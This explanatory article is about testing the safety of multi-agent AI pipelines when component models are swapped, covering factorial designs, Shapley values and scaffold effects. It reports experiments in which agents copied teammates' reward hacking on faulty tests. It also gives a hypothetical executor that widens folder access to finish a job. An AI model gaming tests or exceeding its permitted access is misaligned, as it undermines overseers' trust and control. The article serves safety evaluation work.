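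Testing only half of the eight configurations saves money but creates a new problem. Suppose the planner and executor have the unsafe rates in the 10%, 12%, 12% and 50% table, and replacing the reviewer makes no difference. A standard half design would include these configurations:

| Planner | Executor | Reviewer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | New | 10% |
| New | Old | Old | 12% |
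| Old | New | Old | 12% |
| New | New | New | 50% |

The new reviewer has no effect, but it appears to add 18 points because the average is 30% with the new reviewer and 12% with the old one. In this half, the reviewer is new exactly when the planner and executor are both old or both new, so the tester can't separate the reviewer's effect from the interaction of the other two. With the other four configurations, the new reviewer would appear to remove 18 points. The tester needs all eight configurations to get the correct answer of zero. The 16-configuration design for four models has the same weakness.

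### Failures that need two faults

Two mistakes that cause harm only when they occur together could produce the 50% rate. Suppose 9.9% of runs are unsafe for reasons unrelated to either swap. In some other runs, the company loses a file because the planner leaves out the step "make a backup" and the executor deletes the file without checking that a backup exists. Each old model makes its mistake in one run out of 30, and each new model in 19 out of 30. If the mistakes are independent, both occur in 0.1% of runs with two old models, 2.1% with one new model and 40.1% with two new models. Adding the 9.9% gives 10%, 12% and 50%.

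In the single swaps, the new planner causes little harm because the old executor nearly always checks for a backup. But the new planner leaves out the backup in 63% of runs, which a person could see by reading the plans. A tester who counted both kinds of mistake during the single swaps could multiply the rates and predict the 50% without running the combination. This works only if the tester knows which mistakes to count and one model's mistake doesn't make the other's more or less likely.

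Pipelines are often designed this way. The company added a reviewer so that harm would require two mistakes, a dangerous proposal by the executor and a careless approval by the reviewer. A careless new reviewer may therefore seem safe when tested with a cautious executor, so the company should be especially wary of replacing both models at once.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone on every input but unsafe together. In its example, agents $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are unsafe together if $i = j$ and safe otherwise. Suppose a company uses $\alpha_1$ with $\beta_2$. It can safely replace $\alpha_1$ with $\alpha_3$ or $\beta_2$ with $\beta_3$, but not both. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result with a smaller example, in which two agents can reach a forbidden capability only by combining what each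 can do. Both papers construct their examples for the proof, so they don't show how common such combinations are among real models.

### Sharing the blame

When a failure needs two faults, the apparent effect of each model depends on where the tester starts. From the old pair, replacing either model adds 2 points, so the two effects sum to 4. From the new pair, putting back either old model removes 38 points, so the two effects sum to 76. The pairs actually differ by 40 points, so the first sum misses most of the difference and the second counts much of it twice.

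Shah describes the same problem for two faulty steps in a single run. If the tester redraws one step and keeps the other as recorded, each step looks fully responsible. If the tester redraws both, each can look irrelevant.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which the tester could make the replacements. Let $N$ be the set of roles and $v(S)$ the unsafe rate when the roles in $S$ have new models. The share of role $i$ is

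$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With two roles, there are two orders. The new planner adds 2 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 20. The executor's share is also 20. The two shares add up to the total change of 40, and shares always add up to the total change, however many roles there are.

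Shah tested this approach on an artificial run of three steps that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. The unrounded estimates added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. The correct share for each of the two steps is 0.455, because they have the same role in the failure.

Redrawing one step at a time overcounted in the same example. The correct total of 0.91 implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the earlier faulty step also redraws the later one, so the chance of failure should fall from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the later step should lower it to 30%. These falls of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, but redrawing can remove at most 91.

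A long run has too many possible orders to try, so Shah's software samples random ones. It also runs new attempts each time it needs a failure rate, because reusing old estimates would make the results look more certain than they are. In a pipeline with three roles, the tester can run all eight configurations and apply the formula.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to component swaps in *Who's the MVP?*. Their agent had separate modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on mistakes, with Llama 3 8B as the default model in each. They tested each alternative model in all 16 combinations of the four modules and measured task success. They report that combining modules with high Shapley values reliably improved success, so the values are useful for deciding where to spend money on a better model. The experiment didn't measure safety, and the values describe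 each model's advantage over Llama 3 8B, so they could change with a different default.

Shapley values have a more serious limitation for safety, which is that they don't identify the unsafe combinations. All three of these pipelines give the planner and executor 20 points each:

| Both old | New planner only | New executor only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
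| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A company that installed only the new planner would get an unsafe rate of 12%, 30% or 50%, depending on which pipeline it had. The tester already has to measure every combination to calculate exact Shapley values, so reporting the rates requires no extra tests.

### How often do effects simply add up?

If interactions were always small, single swaps would be enough. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence that interactions are small in scaffolds. The experiment switched five components (planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review) on and off in all 32 combinations. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions that each required several facts. A formula that only added up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation between configurations. Including interactions between pairs raised this to 93.7%,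 but made the formula worse at predicting configurations it had not been fitted to.

However, much of that 91.6% probably comes from one component, the tools. The average score was 0.204 with them and 0.043 without them. An additive formula can also explain a high percentage of the variation and still miss the kind of combination that a safety tester wants to find. One fitted to the 10%, 12%, 12% and 50% table would explain 71% of the variation but predict 1%, 21%, 21% and 41%.

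The formula was also fitted to all 32 combinations, which provide more information than single changes. A tester who started with no components and added one at a time would have measured memory and self-review only in agents without tools, where scores never exceeded 0.099. Liu found that some components hurt in one combination and helped in another. Adding self-review to tools lowered the score by 0.072 with Llama 3.1 8B but raised it by the same amount with the 70B version. Both figures come from a single pass through the questions and measure answer quality, not safety.

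### When the scaffold changes which model looks safer

Gringras's comparison of scaffolds was a full factorial experiment on safety, covering every combination of six models, four benchmarks and four configurations, including plain calls. It collected 62,808 responses before exclusions.

The scaffold that splits a question into parts lowered the overall safety score by 15.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, but raised it by just under a point for Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. A test of whether the scaffolds affected all models equally gave a p-value below $10^{-94}$. The biggest difference was in sycophancy. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a forum post about the same experiment, gives the share of answers that were not sycophantic:

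| | Plain call | Scaffold that splits questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Replacing Opus with Llama lowers the score by 38.0 points in the plain call but by only 2.4 in the scaffold, so the interaction is 35.6 points. Comparing the models only through plain calls would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the swap inside this scaffold. The interaction is not just an artifact of the scoring scale, because the scaffold lowered Opus's score and raised Llama's.

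Part of the scaffold's effect came from the missing answer options. Gringras therefore used 200 questions about bias and common misconceptions to test a version that gave the options back to every part of the scaffold. The table shows how many answers counted as safe.

| Model | Plain call | Options missing | Options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
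| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, between 40% and 66% for the next three models, and none for Llama. This changed the interaction between model and scaffold. With the options missing, the scaffold lowered Opus's score by 16 points and Llama's by 7.5, so it seemed to harm Opus more. Restoring them reduced Opus's loss to 1.5 points and left Llama's at 7.5. A tester who found the original interaction might have concluded that Opus was a poor choice for this scaffold, when the scaffold mostly needed repair. Testers can guard against this mistake by checking what text each model received before they explain an interaction by the models' characters.

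The repair test did not include the sycophancy questions, so nobody knows how much of the 35.6-point interaction would remain after the repair. The experiment also used the same model for every call within a scaffold, so it shows interactions between models and scaffolds but can't show any between two different models.

The choice of scaffold also affects comparisons of models in other benchmarks. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 pairings of a model with a scaffold on 128 sandboxed workflows and found that safety rankings could change substantially from one scaffold to another. Hagag and colleagues found that the best arrangement of agents also depends on the kind of task. A star arrangement was the riskiest on harmful browser tasks, but on harmful programming and desktop tasks a chain was the riskiest and a star was the safest of the multi-agent arrangements.

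### Exchanging models between roles

Testers have to mix models to find interactions between them. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied systems whose agents exchange opinions over five rounds. In one, a model writes code and four reviewers check it for security, speed, correctness and readability. These systems reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among programs the reviewers rated ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round, and several of the same kinds increased with different models.

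The researchers then tried mixed teams. With three models, they tested all six ways of using one to write the code and another to review it. In a second system, which reviewed scientific papers, they tried all six ways of assigning three models to the roles of author, reviewer and meta-reviewer. Mixed coding teams still amplified particular flaws, and mixed reviewing teams still drifted towards favouring some research areas over others. This is evidence against assuming that a reviewer from another developer will catch what the first model misses.

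The models may have interacted even though the problems persisted. Three models can fill three roles in 27 ways, and the six permutations are only the ones that use each model once, so any two of them differ in at least two roles. The permutations can show that a problem occurs in all six arrangements, but they can't separate the effect of a new reviewer from the effect of the other changes made with it.

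*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) compared teams of three different models with teams of three copies of one model. Each team's warrior, forager and miner had to survive in a simulated world where some tasks required them to act together. The experiment measured coordination, not safety. The baseline for each of the six mixed teams was the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored below their baseline on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points overall, although mixed teams scored 1.1 points above it on tasks that an agent could do alone.

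A mixed team can fall below the average without any interaction, simply because its best model is in a role where it makes little difference. With two roles and models $A$ and $B$, the tester can avoid this by running both mixed teams:

$$\frac{u_{AB} + u_{BA}}{2} - \frac{u_{AA} + u_{BB}}{2} = -\frac{I}{2}.$$

Role effects cancel when each model plays each role once, which takes three rotations with three models and three roles. Tessera and colleagues ran two of the three for a team with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models. The team scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, while the single-model teams averaged 11.9%. If the effects added up, the third rotation would have to score about 22%, which is more than the 17.5% that a team of three Geminis achieved. That seems unlikely, so these models probably coordinate worse with each other than with copies of themselves.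 However, each team played only ten games, and a game that rewards coordination may reveal little about which models are safe together.

### When a swap changes the models that stayed

A new model can also change how the remaining models behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

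Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work. The effect varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

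Teammates interact when the effect of replacing one model depends on the others. Suppose a company replaces one honest coder in a team with a model that cheats and gets away with it. If the other agents run on GPT-4.1, their cheating could rise by about 77 points. If they run on Opus 5.5, it might not rise at all. Testing one team would therefore be a poor way to predict the result in the other. Which models copy cheating most may also depend on the task, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

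A reviewer does not necessarily stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. When the warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record didn't label the cheat.

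Removing the model that started the problem may not be enough either. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect. Similarly, Ganesh and colleagues gave one agent in a simulated hiring panel biased instructions for two rounds, and the other agents remained biased after the instructions were gone.

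Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments show how strongly some models respond to a bad example, but not how often replacing a model would introduce one.

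If the ticket tester restores the files and memory before every run, the runs stay independent, but one ticket can't influence the next. Suppose the company's agents can read a log of past tickets. A new executor might widen access to a folder to finish a job, the reviewer might approve it, and the unchanged planner might start including that shortcut in its plans. To detect this, the tester could run tickets in sequences of ten and reset only between sequences. Runs within a sequence would not be independent, so 200 tickets would provide only 20 separate observations.

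### When single swaps are enough

If the company is replacing only its executor, it can test that change directly with a single swap in its own pipeline. The result includes any interaction between the new executor and the current planner and reviewer. The company doesn't need to know how large that interaction is, and testing planners it doesn't intend to install would waste money.

If the company is replacing two models at once, it should test the new pair against the old one. That takes two configurations instead of four, and in the example about 17 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 50%. If the new pair passes, the company can install it. If it fails, testing the two single swaps can help show whether one model is responsible or only the combination. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend testing together the planner and executor that will be used.

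When there are too many combinations to test, single swaps are also a reasonable way to search for the roles that matter. They will reveal a model that is dangerous with almost any partner, but they can miss a role that matters only under other conditions, like the aggregator whose model made no difference while it couldn't see the source. The tester can reduce this risk by counting mistakes at each stage and by running a few combinations in which one model is supposed to catch the other's errors.

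The company is most likely to miss an interaction when it approves changes in parallel. Suppose one team tests the new planner with the old executor, another tests the new executor with the old planner, and each finds 12%. Both results are within a five-point margin, so the company installs both models on the same day and gets 50%. If it had installed the planner first and then tested the executor in the updated pipeline, the second test would have shown a rise from 12% to 50%.
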